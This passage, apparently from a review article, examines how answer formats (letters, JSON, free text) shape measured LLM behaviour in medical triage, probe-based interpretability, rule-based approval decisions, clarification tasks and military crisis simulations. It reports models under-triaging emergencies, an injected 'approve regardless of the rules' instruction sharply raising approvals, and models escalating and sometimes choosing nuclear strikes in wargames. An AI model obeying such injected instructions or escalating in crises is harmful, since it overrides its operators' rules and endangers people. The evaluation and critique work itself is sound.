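| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The rate for free-text patient messages counts both judges' labels for each of the 48 replies, or 96 labels in total. Of these labels, 48 were below D, and all 48 were C, so neither judge read any of the replies as advising the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks.

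For the stripped prompt, the rate depends heavily on the judge. The first judge put 11 of the 24 replies below D (46%), and the second put 6 there (25%). Most of the difference comes from six replies about DKA without laboratory results. The first judge read one of them as an emergency recommendation, and the second read five that way. An evaluator using only one judge would not have seen this disagreement.

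The 50.0% for free text is close to the original 51.6%, but the two figures come from different mistakes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged DKA only when it had the laboratory results, whereas the six models answering in free text did so only when they didn't have them.

The table also limits how much of ChatGPT Health's result the format can explain. The six models answered the original prompt, with the same letters and instructions, and under-triaged in 16.7% of responses, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. On asthma with measurements, the six models chose emergency care every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. The comparison isn't exact because ChatGPT Health also answered variants with dismissive relatives and obstacles to care, but these did not significantly change how often it under-triaged clear cases. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the product,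 which ran on a smaller model (GPT-5 mini, according to the study's log) with settings that outsiders can't inspect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test the product in free text, so its under-triage rate could be higher or lower in an ordinary chat.

For asthma with symptoms only, the six models often under-triaged in every format. They chose emergency care in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in 2 of 12 when answering with a single letter, and they never clearly recommended it in a free-text reply to the patient message. Either the models tend to make the same mistake, or the correct answer for this vignette is debatable.

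### The clinician's audit

The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of free-text replies. A physician on the team audited the judges by reading a sample of replies that deliberately overrepresented difficult cases. In the follow-up part of the audit, the physician's reading of what each reply literally recommended always matched at least one judge's, so the judges were mostly reading the text as a specialist would.

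The physician disagreed with the benchmark much more than with the judges. The physician's own view of the right level of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range in fewer than half of those follow-up cases. The sample included one reply each to the symptoms-only versions of the DKA and asthma cases. The physician read both replies as recommending C, considered C appropriate, and rated both safe. Across the audit, the physician rated the advice safe in 20 of 23 replies.

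If C is appropriate for the symptom-only DKA case, the scores reverse, because the free-text replies that the judges labelled C would be correct and all 12 forced letters would be over-triage. Which format is more accurate on this case therefore depends on whether C is medically appropriate, and neither format's results can settle that.

One physician from the team criticising the study isn't enough to overturn the original labels, which three physicians assigned independently with an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But the reasons Ramaswamy and colleagues give for treating these cases as emergencies rely largely on measurements. For asthma, they cite raised carbon dioxide, reduced peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) and low blood oxygen, and for DKA, the blood chemistry. The symptom-only versions left out those values but kept the label D. Fraile Navarro and colleagues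 add that a patient with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading. They think a realistic DKA case without one would involve a person who doesn't yet know they have diabetes, which would be a different vignette.

Leaving out the two symptom-only vignettes makes the format effect much smaller but doesn't remove it. On the two vignettes with measurements, under-triage is 0% with either kind of letter prompt, 4% with the stripped prompt and 19% for patient messages answered in free text. All of these errors are in the asthma case, whose emergency label the physician also disputed.

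### Conditional answers

Conditional plans also appeared outside the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched the 720 free-text replies to patient messages for phrases typical of such plans and found that 60% made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 replies did. The rate was also 60% for the stripped prompt, so the patient's language did not cause the conditional plans. These models usually give triage advice this way when they aren't asked to pick a level.

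The models also tried to get the missing information. They asked the patient at least one direct question in 37% of replies, and asked for a measurement before deciding in 9%. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its replies and Claude Opus in 17%. A judge that looks only for a main recommendation would miss this difference, which a patient would notice immediately.

The 60% is an upper bound on how often the format hides an undecided answer, because some of the researchers' examples do contain a decision. "If the tightness returns within four hours, go now" gives a decision for the present and a plan for later, which doctors routinely add to advice they are sure of. Scoring the main recommendation is reasonable in that case. But it loses the actual decision in a reply like "Go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250", which leaves the present decision open until the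 patient does a test. A keyword search can't reliably separate the two kinds of reply, and the researchers caution that nobody coded the replies by hand.

Different categories might work better. In an additional test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient. The models then chose between emergency department, urgent care, routine appointment and self-care. "Urgent care" probably fits "be seen today" better than "within 24 to 48 hours" does. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 88.3%, the highest scores in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%. Each model configuration answered each case only once. The test also doesn't show whether the new instructions or the new categories helped, because both changed together.

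The same test had a parser error like those described in earlier sections. The first version of the program that read the chosen category couldn't handle Markdown, so it wrongly recorded over-triage by models that used Markdown in their answers. The researchers later corrected the program.

### The patient's next message

A free-text reply to one message is closer to ordinary use than a forced letter is, but it still differs in two ways. First, the message is unusually complete. Few patients would list their blood pressure, respiratory rate and blood pH in one paragraph, and real patients also misdescribe symptoms and leave out important details. Second, the conversation stops after the model's first reply. A third of the replies contained a question that went unanswered, and the judges scored them as if the model had finished. The forced letter has a related fault, because it records the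 model's best guess and the model can't ask a question first.

This affects how to read OpenAI's objection to the original study. If ChatGPT Health depends on follow-up questions, a test that forbids them may underestimate it. But a product that works well only when the patient answers could do badly with patients who close the window after the first reply, and neither a letter choice nor a single free-text reply measures how often that happens. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues more broadly that such tools should be judged by how they perform in real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

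Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with a scripted second turn, which they call the most important experiment missing from this literature, including their own work. The evaluator writes the patient's answers in advance. If the model asks about glucose, for example, the script supplies the reading, and the evaluator scores the recommendation that follows. A fixed script gives every model the same facts if it asks for them, whereas a patient played by another language model might volunteer a symptom in one run and omit it in the next.

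The original vignettes already contain much of such a script, since each one without measurements is paired with one that includes them. For the DKA case, the opening message could be the symptom-only version, and the scripted answers could give the glucose and ketone levels from the paired version. A model that requested those values and then sent the patient to the emergency department would get credit for both steps. If it didn't request them, it would have to decide from the symptoms alone, as it does now.

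A model may ask something that the script doesn't cover, and a default reply such as "I don't know" could itself make it more cautious. Matching the model's questions to the scripted answers also requires another parser, which can make mistakes. The model's last reply may still be conditional, which leaves the evaluator with the original problem, though probably less often, because the patient has already supplied the facts that most of the conditions depended on. The evaluator could end half of the conversations with a request for a letter and leave the other half in prose, to test whether the format still changes the recorded decision once the model has the information it asked for.

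## Where in the model the answer format acts

Researchers can't tell from the triage replies alone whether a model that writes "be seen today" and a model that answers D have assessed the patient differently. With open-weight models, they can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues did this with three small models and the same 60 vignettes in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), released in May and revised in October.

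The study compared two hypotheses about where the answer format acts. According to the representation-shift hypothesis, a multiple-choice instruction changes how the model represents the case as it reads it. For example, the model might register a dangerous symptom less strongly. Its internal representation of the case's medical content and urgency should therefore differ between the free-text and multiple-choice formats. According to the output-mapping hypothesis, the model represents the case in the same way in both formats, and the format affects only how it turns that representation into an answer. Its internal activity should then match across formats while it reads the case and differ when it answers.

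### Probes and sparse autoencoders

For every token in the prompt, a model computes a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. A linear probe tests whether a particular fact can be read from that list. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, give the formula:

ŷ = σ(w · r + b)

Here r is the list of numbers at one token and one layer. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the weighted sum plus b into a number between 0 and 1. In the triage study, the probe predicted whether the case was an emergency. The study measured the probe's success by ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

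A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the same list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

r ≈ c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each d_i is a fixed pattern called a feature, f_i is how active that feature is at this token, and c is a constant. The dictionaries for the Gemma models have 16,384 features, but in the 4B model only about 57 are active at a typical token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most. Fraile Navarro and colleagues chose three medical features for each model. For the two larger models, they looked for features that responded to the triage cases but not to 30 everyday questions, such as how often to feed a puppy. These features detect medical content in general rather than urgency.

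### The same message with and without an answer key

Each model received the same patient message in two conditions. In one, the researchers added the four triage levels, labelled A to D, and an instruction to reply with one letter. In the other, the prompt ended with the message. Two judge models read the free-text replies, and a reply counted as correct only if both judges matched it to an accepted level.

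| Model | Letter | Free text | Difference | Letter, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | +16.7 | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | −10.0 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | −6.7 | 75.4% |

The differences for the two Gemma models were statistically significant (p = 0.031 for each), but Qwen's was not (p = 0.45). Qwen's gap is four cases, and in two of them the letter was correct and the judges only disagreed about the prose. The better format depended on the model, as it did with the larger commercial models.

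The 4B model's gain from free text came mostly from one kind of error. In 14 cases, its free-text answer was clearly correct and its letter was wrong. In 13 of these, it chose B (the next few weeks), but both judges read its free-text answer as C (24 to 48 hours). It got all four clear-cut emergencies wrong in both formats.

### Urgency in the patient's message

The researchers tested the probes at the patient's message and at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. The table gives the ROC-AUC for the letter prompt, then for free text.

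| Model | Patient's message | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The study's design guaranteed most of the result in the first column, so it is weaker evidence against a representation shift than it appears. These models compute each token's numbers from that token and the ones before it. The answer key came after the patient's message, so it couldn't change how the model had represented the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this. When they compared activity within the message only, randomly chosen features matched across the two formats almost as perfectly as the medical ones.

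The researchers also found that the medical features were most active in the patient's message, rather than in the answer key, in at least 98.3% of comparisons. This shows that the features track the patient's description, but it doesn't rule out that an instruction changes how a model processes that description. Testing this requires putting the instruction before the patient's message. The researchers did so in one experiment, but they used it to predict which answers would change between formats, not to repeat the urgency test.

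The near-perfect scores may also be too high. The researchers tested the probes by leaving one case out of the training data at a time, but each scenario has two versions with the same correct level. Unless they also left out the other version, the probe had already been trained on the same scenario. Wong and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping all the options from each question together, in either the training data or the test data.

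### The last token before the answer

Urgency was harder to read at the last token of the letter prompt, as the output-mapping hypothesis predicts. But it was about as hard to read at the end of the free-text prompt, so this loss alone can't explain why the two formats led to different answers.

The probe results also don't match what the models did next. For Qwen, the probe did no better than guessing at the last token, yet the model chose an accepted letter in 75% of cases. The information must have reached the answer by a route that the probe missed, perhaps because later layers can still draw on the patient's message. For the 4B model, the probe could still read urgency fairly easily at the last token, which shows that the information was present but not that the model used it. The model chose the emergency room in only 2 of 1,380 prompts with shuffled options.

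At the last token of the letter prompt, the medical features were inactive in all 60 cases for every model. The researchers also estimated how much each active feature pushed the model towards each letter. In the Gemma models, features that were most active after the patient's message, mainly on the answer key, accounted for 93.2% and 91.9% of the total estimated push, and the medical features accounted for none.

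These figures fit the output-mapping hypothesis but are weaker evidence than they seem. A feature that detects medical words is unlikely to be active at the end of an instruction about letters. The medical features were not among the 20 most active at the end of the free-text prompt either. A feature that responds most to "Go to the ER now" counts as an answer-key feature, even if it represents the model's judgement about the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say they don't yet know what the answer-key features encode.

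The study also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description, on the 12B model. At the end of the patient's message, the medical content was the main subject of the description in all 60 cases. After the answer key, the main subject was always the quiz format, and the medical content was secondary. The model therefore seems to still represent the case, but less prominently, as it prepares to answer with a letter. The descriptions don't show whether its assessment of the patient has changed.

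All these measurements come from the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the study can't separate errors in choosing the letter from the loss of the reasoning that a free-text reply allows.

### Shuffled options and deferred answers

The 4B model chose B so often that it might have been favoring the letter itself. To check, the researchers assigned the four letters to the triage levels in all 23 other possible ways for each case. The three models chose the same letter as before only 21 to 23% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance, whereas a model with a fixed preference for B would have kept choosing B. They chose the same level of care 64.5% (4B), 80.3% (12B) and 82.6% (Qwen) of the time.

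Shuffling also raised the 4B model's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. Almost all of free text's apparent advantage for this model therefore came from one arrangement of the answer key, which listed the levels from least to most urgent. The study doesn't explain why that arrangement led the model to choose too low a level. For the other two models, letters still scored 4.6 and 7.1 points higher than free text after shuffling.

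Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested whether free text scored differently because the models were deferring the decision. They let the judges label a reply "deferred" if it made the recommendation depend on missing information and didn't commit to any level. Both judges used this label for none of the 4B model's 60 replies, four of the 12B model's and two of Qwen's. The 60% figure for conditional advice from the commercial models isn't comparable, because it included replies that also made a clear recommendation. A clinician who read 16 selected replies agreed with the judges on 14, and considered three of the 12B model's four deferrals appropriate.

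According to the paper, deferral explained none of the 12B model's gap, because the judges matched all four of its deferred replies to an accepted level when they had to choose a letter. The paper's list of cases contradicts this for one patient with symptoms of high blood pressure. The model advised the emergency room for a reading above 180/120, a clinic the same or next day for a reading of 140 to 180, and an appointment within two weeks for anything lower. The judges chose B, but the accepted levels were C and D. Deferral may therefore explain one case in a gap of about six.

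### Other studies of internal states

Wong and colleagues found more direct evidence that models choose the letter in a separate step. They tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, which was also in the triage study, on school science questions with four options. As soon as the model had read the last option, a probe could identify which option it would choose. The letter could be identified only later, close to the point where the model answered. To separate the two signals, they reassigned the letters but kept the option texts in the same order. The early signal still matched the position of the chosen text, while the late signal matched its new letter.

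A model could therefore choose the right option and still attach the wrong letter to it. But the experiment had no free-text condition, and the choice appeared only after the model had read all the options, so the list itself may have influenced that choice.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap between what can be read from a model and what it answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, probes trained on each benchmark's correct answers were more accurate than the models' own answers. Some of that lead may reflect what the probes learned in training rather than knowledge the models failed to use. Other probes predicted which option the model would choose, often with more than 90% accuracy.

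Other experiments suggest that the format affects more than the choice of letter. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of simple relations, such as words and their opposites, as open questions or in multiple-choice form. They then summed the outputs of the few internal components that most influenced the answer to form a "function vector". For the same relation, the function vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common. In the earlier *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), function vectors from multiple-choice prompts clustered together even when the relations differed.

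Opiełka and colleagues also found components that represented a relation more consistently across formats. In every model, the five most consistent components and the five most influential ones did not overlap. To test each set's effect, they added its output to Llama 3.1 70B just before it responded to the word "salty". The function vector from open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket, the start of a lettered answer, by 53 points. The more consistent components, taken from the same multiple-choice prompts, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

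These results partly support output mapping, since some representation of the content stays in place when the format changes. But the parts of the model that drive the answer differ substantially between formats. The format was also present from the first example in these prompts, so it could affect how the model processed everything after that. The tasks involved single words, so the results may not carry over to medical cases.

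### Probes that pick up something else

A probe that appears to detect a model's reasoning or beliefs may be detecting the format of the prompt. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes perfectly distinguished three types of reasoning, but each type came from a different dataset with its own format. When the researchers removed the format differences, accuracy fell to chance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem in tests of whether models recognise evaluations by presenting both test questions and ordinary requests in rigid and casual formats.

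A probe's predictions can also reflect how difficult a question is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), simple measures such as prompt length were better than probes of a model's internal state at predicting, on new data, whether the model would answer correctly. Difficulty may also explain another result of the triage study, in which the 4B model's internal state after the letter prompt predicted which answers would change in free text, with a ROC-AUC of 0.77 to 0.78. The probe may have recognised borderline cases, where any alteration of the prompt is more likely to change the answer.

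### Changing the internal activity

Altering the internal activity and checking whether the answer changes would give stronger evidence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried this on the 4B model. In one test they removed three features linked to the answer key, and in another they pushed the activity on letter prompts towards its average for free text. At most 2 of the 60 answers changed, and both stayed within the accepted levels. But removing the features took away only about 0.4% of the activity at a typical token, and the strongest push amounted to only 6.7%, so the format could still act through these features.

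*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar failure in another safety-critical task. Probes of a Qwen model separated hazardous from benign cases with a ROC-AUC of 0.982, but adjusting the model's sparse-autoencoder features corrected none of its errors. Another method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct detections wrong. The paper describes a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its output, but this seems to be the difference between two unlike measures, the ROC-AUC and the share of hazards the model detected (65 of 144, or 45%).

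Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to copy the activity at the end of one prompt into the model as it processes the other. If copying from free text changed the 4B model's letter from B to C, this would be causal evidence that the format acts at that point. The copied activity may also transfer the format, as the multiple-choice function vector did when it produced a bracket, so the model might start writing a paragraph instead of giving a letter.

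## Approvals, preference tasks and military crises: actions chosen from a list or written freely

Doctors can disagree about how urgently a patient needs care, which makes triage errors hard to count. A written rule with a numerical threshold leaves much less room for disagreement. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) used such rules to test whether an emotional story would sway a model's decision. They also tested whether JSON output had hidden such an effect.

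They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency care. In one, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, and the rule requires at least 680, so the right decision is to deny. The prompt then adds either an emotional story about hardship and danger or a neutral passage of similar length, for example about a botanical garden. Neither changes the credit score. The measure is the shift in approvals:

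shift = approval rate with the emotional story − approval rate with the neutral passage

In the main experiment, eight models answered in JSON, and the shift was −0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). When the researchers changed a fact that mattered, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly in 82.2% of checks, so rigidity alone doesn't explain the near-zero shift.

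### The same stories in JSON and in free text

A model that only has to fill in APPROVE or DENY has little room for reasoning that could lead to a sympathetic decision. Chun and Elkins tested whether this explained the result by running 5,760 prompts, covering eight models, nine cases, two passages and two answer formats, with 20 runs of each combination. The JSON format had fields for the decision, the rules cited, the facts used and the inadmissible facts ignored. The free-text prompt told the model to explain its reasoning and state its decision.

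| | JSON | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a readable decision | 2,765 of 2,880 (96.0%) | 2,880 of 2,880 (100%) |
| Shift in approvals, percentage points | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 95% interval | −4.0 to +2.9 | −4.2 to +2.8 |

The two shifts differ by 0.2 points before rounding, and Chun and Elkins conclude that the JSON format doesn't cause the models' robustness. This is good evidence that JSON wasn't suppressing a strong tendency to give in to sad stories, since no such tendency appeared in free text.

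The evidence against a small effect is weaker. The paper gives no interval for the difference between the two shifts, but if the two arms are independent, its half-width is about √(3.45² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points, so the difference could lie between about −5 and +5. Chun and Elkins call a shift negligible only if it is within 3 points of zero. The published intervals are about as wide as if every reply were an independent draw with a one-third chance of approval, but most of these cases get the same answer on nearly every run. Comparing the two passages within each case would remove the variation between cases and might narrow the range.

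Because the effect is near zero, the comparison also can't show whether JSON changes the size of a real effect. If JSON halved every influence on a model's choices, an experiment of this size would detect a drop from 20 points in free text to 10, but not a drop from 0.4 to 0.2. The study therefore doesn't establish that a model that does respond to emotional stories would respond equally in both formats.

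Repeating two other tests from the same study in free text would say more about the effect of format than repeating the clear-cut cases. In the first, an inserted instruction to approve regardless of the rules raised the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%, a large effect that a change of format could alter. The second was a borderline grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". There, the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, though with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9.

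### Whether the approval rate changed

The shift compares two passages within one format, so it doesn't measure the effect of the format itself. Suppose a model approves 34% of requests in JSON and 44% in free text, whichever passage it reads. The shift is zero in both formats, and so is the difference between the shifts, even though the approval rate is 10 points higher in free text.

Chun and Elkins report the shifts but not the approval rate for each format, so their comparison doesn't show whether the models approved more often when they wrote freely. The rules call for approval, or for priority care, in three of the nine cases. The approval rate in a baseline JSON run was close to that, at 33.8%, so a very different rate in free text would have meant more mistakes. Even if the rates were equal, decisions in individual cases could differ. A table of decisions by case and format would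 answer the question, and the researchers must already have the data.

Besides changing the notation, the free-text prompt asked for reasoning and dropped the field in which the model listed the facts it had ignored. Chun and Elkins tested that field separately by comparing the full JSON form with one that had only the decision and the rules cited. The shifts were −0.9 and −0.1 points, so the list of ignored facts probably wasn't protecting the models.

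### Readable replies and missing ones

The program extracted a decision from 100% of the free-text replies, but it may not have recorded every decision correctly. It found an explicit label in 61.9% of replies and relied on bold type in 14.8%. In another 19.5%, it took the first match, which may be the wrong one if a reply names both decisions.

Parser errors of this kind can't create a shift if they are equally common with both passages. They make a real one look smaller. With the sensitivity s and specificity f defined earlier,

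recorded shift = true shift × (s + f − 1)

If both are 96%, the recorded shift is 92% of the true one, so the errors hardly matter here. They would matter more if the emotional stories caused them, for example if the model repeated the applicant's plea for approval before denying the application.

Missing JSON replies can make a shift appear in the combined results when no individual case has one. Chun and Elkins also tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and found a shift of exactly zero in all nine cases. The combined shifts were still −3.3 points for DeepSeek R1 and +0.7 points for o3-mini, because the models failed to produce usable output in 11.7% and 24.2% of runs, respectively, and these failures were unevenly spread across cases and passages.

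Suppose a model always approves one loan and always denies another, and it sees each loan 20 times with each passage. Its approval rate is 50% with both passages. If 10 of the approvals written after the emotional story are unreadable, the approval rate with that story becomes 10 out of 30, or 33%. The shift is then −17 points, although the model hasn't changed any decisions. Calculating the shift within each loan and then averaging gives the correct answer of zero.

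Mistral 7B, the only model in the main experiment with a statistically significant shift, may have the same problem. Its output was unusable in 24.6% of runs with the neutral passage and 17.8% with the emotional one. Its shift was −2.6 points, and Chun and Elkins calculate that the difference in missing replies could account for a shift of up to 5.8 points.

### Three output requirements for one set of tasks

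*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports decisions separately for each way of asking. Its tasks test whether a model can identify when it needs more information. In one, four residents rank four apartments, and the rule is to pick the apartment whose worst ranking by any resident is best. The prompt leaves out how one resident would order two of the apartments.

The missing comparison matters only if it could change which apartment wins. If it is between apartments 1 and 3, apartment 1 wins either way, and the model should choose it. If it is between apartments 1 and 2, the resident's answer decides which of them wins, so the model should ask. In other tasks, the rule the household uses is unspecified, or no apartment meets the limits on rent and commuting time. When no apartment meets the limits, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to them and name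 an apartment that then qualifies.

A program works out the right decision for each task, then checks the model's decision and the content that goes with it (the action, question or proposed change). GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 2,160 tasks under three output requirements. The original prompt asked for a JSON object but described its fields loosely, with phrases such as "structured clarification object when applicable". The explicit version specified the permitted values and the contents of each field. The third version also asked for evidence, such as the best apartment under each possible order of preference.

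| Model | Correct decision: original / explicit / with evidence | Correct decision and content: original / explicit / with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% / 94.6% / 97.6% | 50.8% / 94.4% / 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% / 90.6% / 94.2% | 32.2% / 87.1% / 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% / 95.8% / 97.0% | 50.8% / 95.8% / 97.0% |

Little of the explicit version's large gain in the right-hand column came from better decisions. With the explicit requirements, Astra gave 942 more fully correct answers but only 43 more correct decisions. The rest of the gain came from a drop in correct decisions with rejected content, from 903 to 4. Better decisions account for 104 of Claude's 1,187 additional fully correct answers and 80 of Gemini's 971.

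Much of the rejected content may have been good. In a larger run with the original prompt, Astra correctly decided to relax a limit in all 720 tasks that called for it, but the checker rejected all 720 answers because Astra had left the main action field empty. In some of the answers that Li and colleagues inspected, Astra had written the resulting action in another field, and the prompt had not consistently specified where to put it. An evaluator who looked only at the combined score would conclude that Astra can't repair an impossible request, when the problem was a mismatch between the prompt and the format the checker required.

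### When the decision changed too

Better parsing can't explain the smaller net gain in correct decisions, because all of Astra's replies were readable under all three requirements. With the explicit version, Astra made 32 more correct decisions on tasks with a missing preference and 23 more on tasks with an unspecified rule, but 12 fewer on tasks about limits.

Each model answered each task once per requirement, so chance probably accounts for some of the changed decisions, as in *The Format Tax*. Li and colleagues could check how many, because their main evaluation used the same original prompts and so already serves as a repeat run.

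Chance can't explain the gain in their other comparison, which used 1,080 tasks in matched pairs, built so that the model couldn't tell from selected surface features whether to act or intervene. With the explicit requirements, Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 86.2% to 99.2%. It corrected 142 wrong decisions and got 2 wrong that it had previously got right. Most of the gain came from tasks with a missing preference, where its share rose from 65.6% to 98.9%. Claude rose from 86.9% to 93.4% and Gemini from 95.5% to 98.3%.

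The explicit version gave the models no new facts about the apartments, but it required a question to name a resident and the two options to compare. A model that has to write this down may be more likely to check whether the comparison matters. The request for evidence goes further, because the model has to work out the answer under each possibility. The requirement therefore probably changed the reasoning, even though all three models were already set to reason before answering. In *The Format Tax*, hidden reasoning removed most of the loss from JSON and other notations, but what the fields ask for evidently still affects a model that reasons first.

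All three versions requested JSON, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have decided better or worse in free text. It does show that results can differ as much between two JSON prompts as they did between JSON and prose in many earlier experiments.

An older test with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B seems to contradict the main result. On 360 tasks, the explicit requirements lowered correct decisions from 77.2% to 74.7%, and the request for evidence lowered them to 71.1%. But the model gave no answer in 53 of the 360 runs with explicit requirements. Of the 307 answers it gave, 269 (88%) contained the right decision. Leaving out the failures may overstate accuracy, since the model may fail more often on hard tasks, but a model that reaches the length limit before answering hasn't made a wrong decision. When Li and colleagues raised that limit from 2,048 to 3,072 tokens for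 the original prompt, accuracy rose by 7.8 points.

### Choosing a finished answer

Li and colleagues also compared writing an answer with picking one. They gave the models 1,080 of the same tasks with four complete answers, exactly one of them correct. In two of the answers the model would take an action, and in the other two it would ask a question or change a limit. Each letter was correct equally often, so a model couldn't raise its overall score by favoring one letter.

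| Model | Correct decision, writing the answer | Correct decision, picking from four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.6% | 83.4% |

Picking from a list was harder for Claude than writing its own answer, even though the list included the correct answer and left out some of the possible mistakes. When picking, Claude asked a needless question or changed a limit needlessly in 174 of the 540 tasks where it should have acted, compared with 89 when writing. But it missed fewer necessary interventions, 5 instead of 12. The list seems to have made Claude readier to intervene, perhaps because it included two well-formed interventions that Claude would not have written unprompted.

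A reminder in the prompt that questions and changes were available had no such effect. With the explicit requirements already in place, the reminder slightly reduced needless interventions for all three models. So the effect on Claude probably depends on seeing complete candidate answers, not just on knowing that it may ask.

These arms were matched, and they show that a list can change decisions in opposite directions for different models. The written answers still had to follow a schema, so the comparison doesn't test free text. But it is a useful warning for military simulations, where researchers often give a model a list of actions and treat its choices as a measure of aggression.

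### Counting escalation from a list

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each of their simulations, one language model played the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 turns. The countries chose from a list of 27 actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. The researchers sorted the actions into groups and gave each group a score:

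| Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

Adding up the scores makes it easy to count escalation and compare it across models without interpreting a paragraph of strategy. All five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

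The total depends on the chosen weights. A country that makes eight shows of force scores 32, while a country that carries out one violent attack scores 28. Someone who thinks an attack is always worse would rank them the other way round. Reporting how often each kind of action occurs would let readers apply their own weights instead.

The list limits what a country can do, and it can introduce options the model would not have considered. A model that picks a nuclear attack from a list has shown that it will choose one when offered, but it might never have proposed one in a plan of its own. Given free text, it might instead have proposed a compromise that was not on the list. The names and order of the actions can also affect the choice, as the letter A did in the repeated games described earlier.

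### Comparing a model with human players

A list of actions is more realistic when the human decision-makers choose from the same list. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises at American universities. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, an actor such as Japan or the European Union made one economic, one security and one political choice, each from a list of three to six actions. The models also wrote a justification.

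In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. They may be right, but the second-round figures are about what guessing would produce, since a random choice from three to six options would match the students' choice between 17% and 33% of the time. Each of these figures also rests on at most 45 decisions, and another group of students might have chosen differently.

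The exercises also rate each action on a six-level scale from low to extreme severity. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, which Solopova and colleagues describe as systematic escalation. Confirming this would require knowing how severe the available actions were in each round. If the options had severity levels 1, 2 and 3 in one round and 3, 4 and 5 in the next, a model that always picked the middle one would move from 2 to 4 without any change in its attitude to risk. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the severity of each choice with the average severity of the available options.

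The severity score measures how forceful an action is, and the written justification shows how the model presents it. Solopova and colleagues had GPT-4o label the arguments in the justifications and found that the models mostly wrote about stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A model can give a peaceful justification for a severe action, such as sending warships to keep a region stable. But the justification can't show what the model would have done without the list, because it explains a choice the model had to make from the options given.

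### Free-form plans and text similarity

In their 2024 paper *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models to respond to a simulated crisis in free text instead of choosing from a list. They measured how much the responses to the same situation differed, using a metric based on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as exact wording.

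BERTScore represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then finds the closest match for each token in the other text. For texts x and y, with every list scaled to length one, the calculation is

R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

P = (1/|y|) Σ_j max_i (x_i · y_j)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

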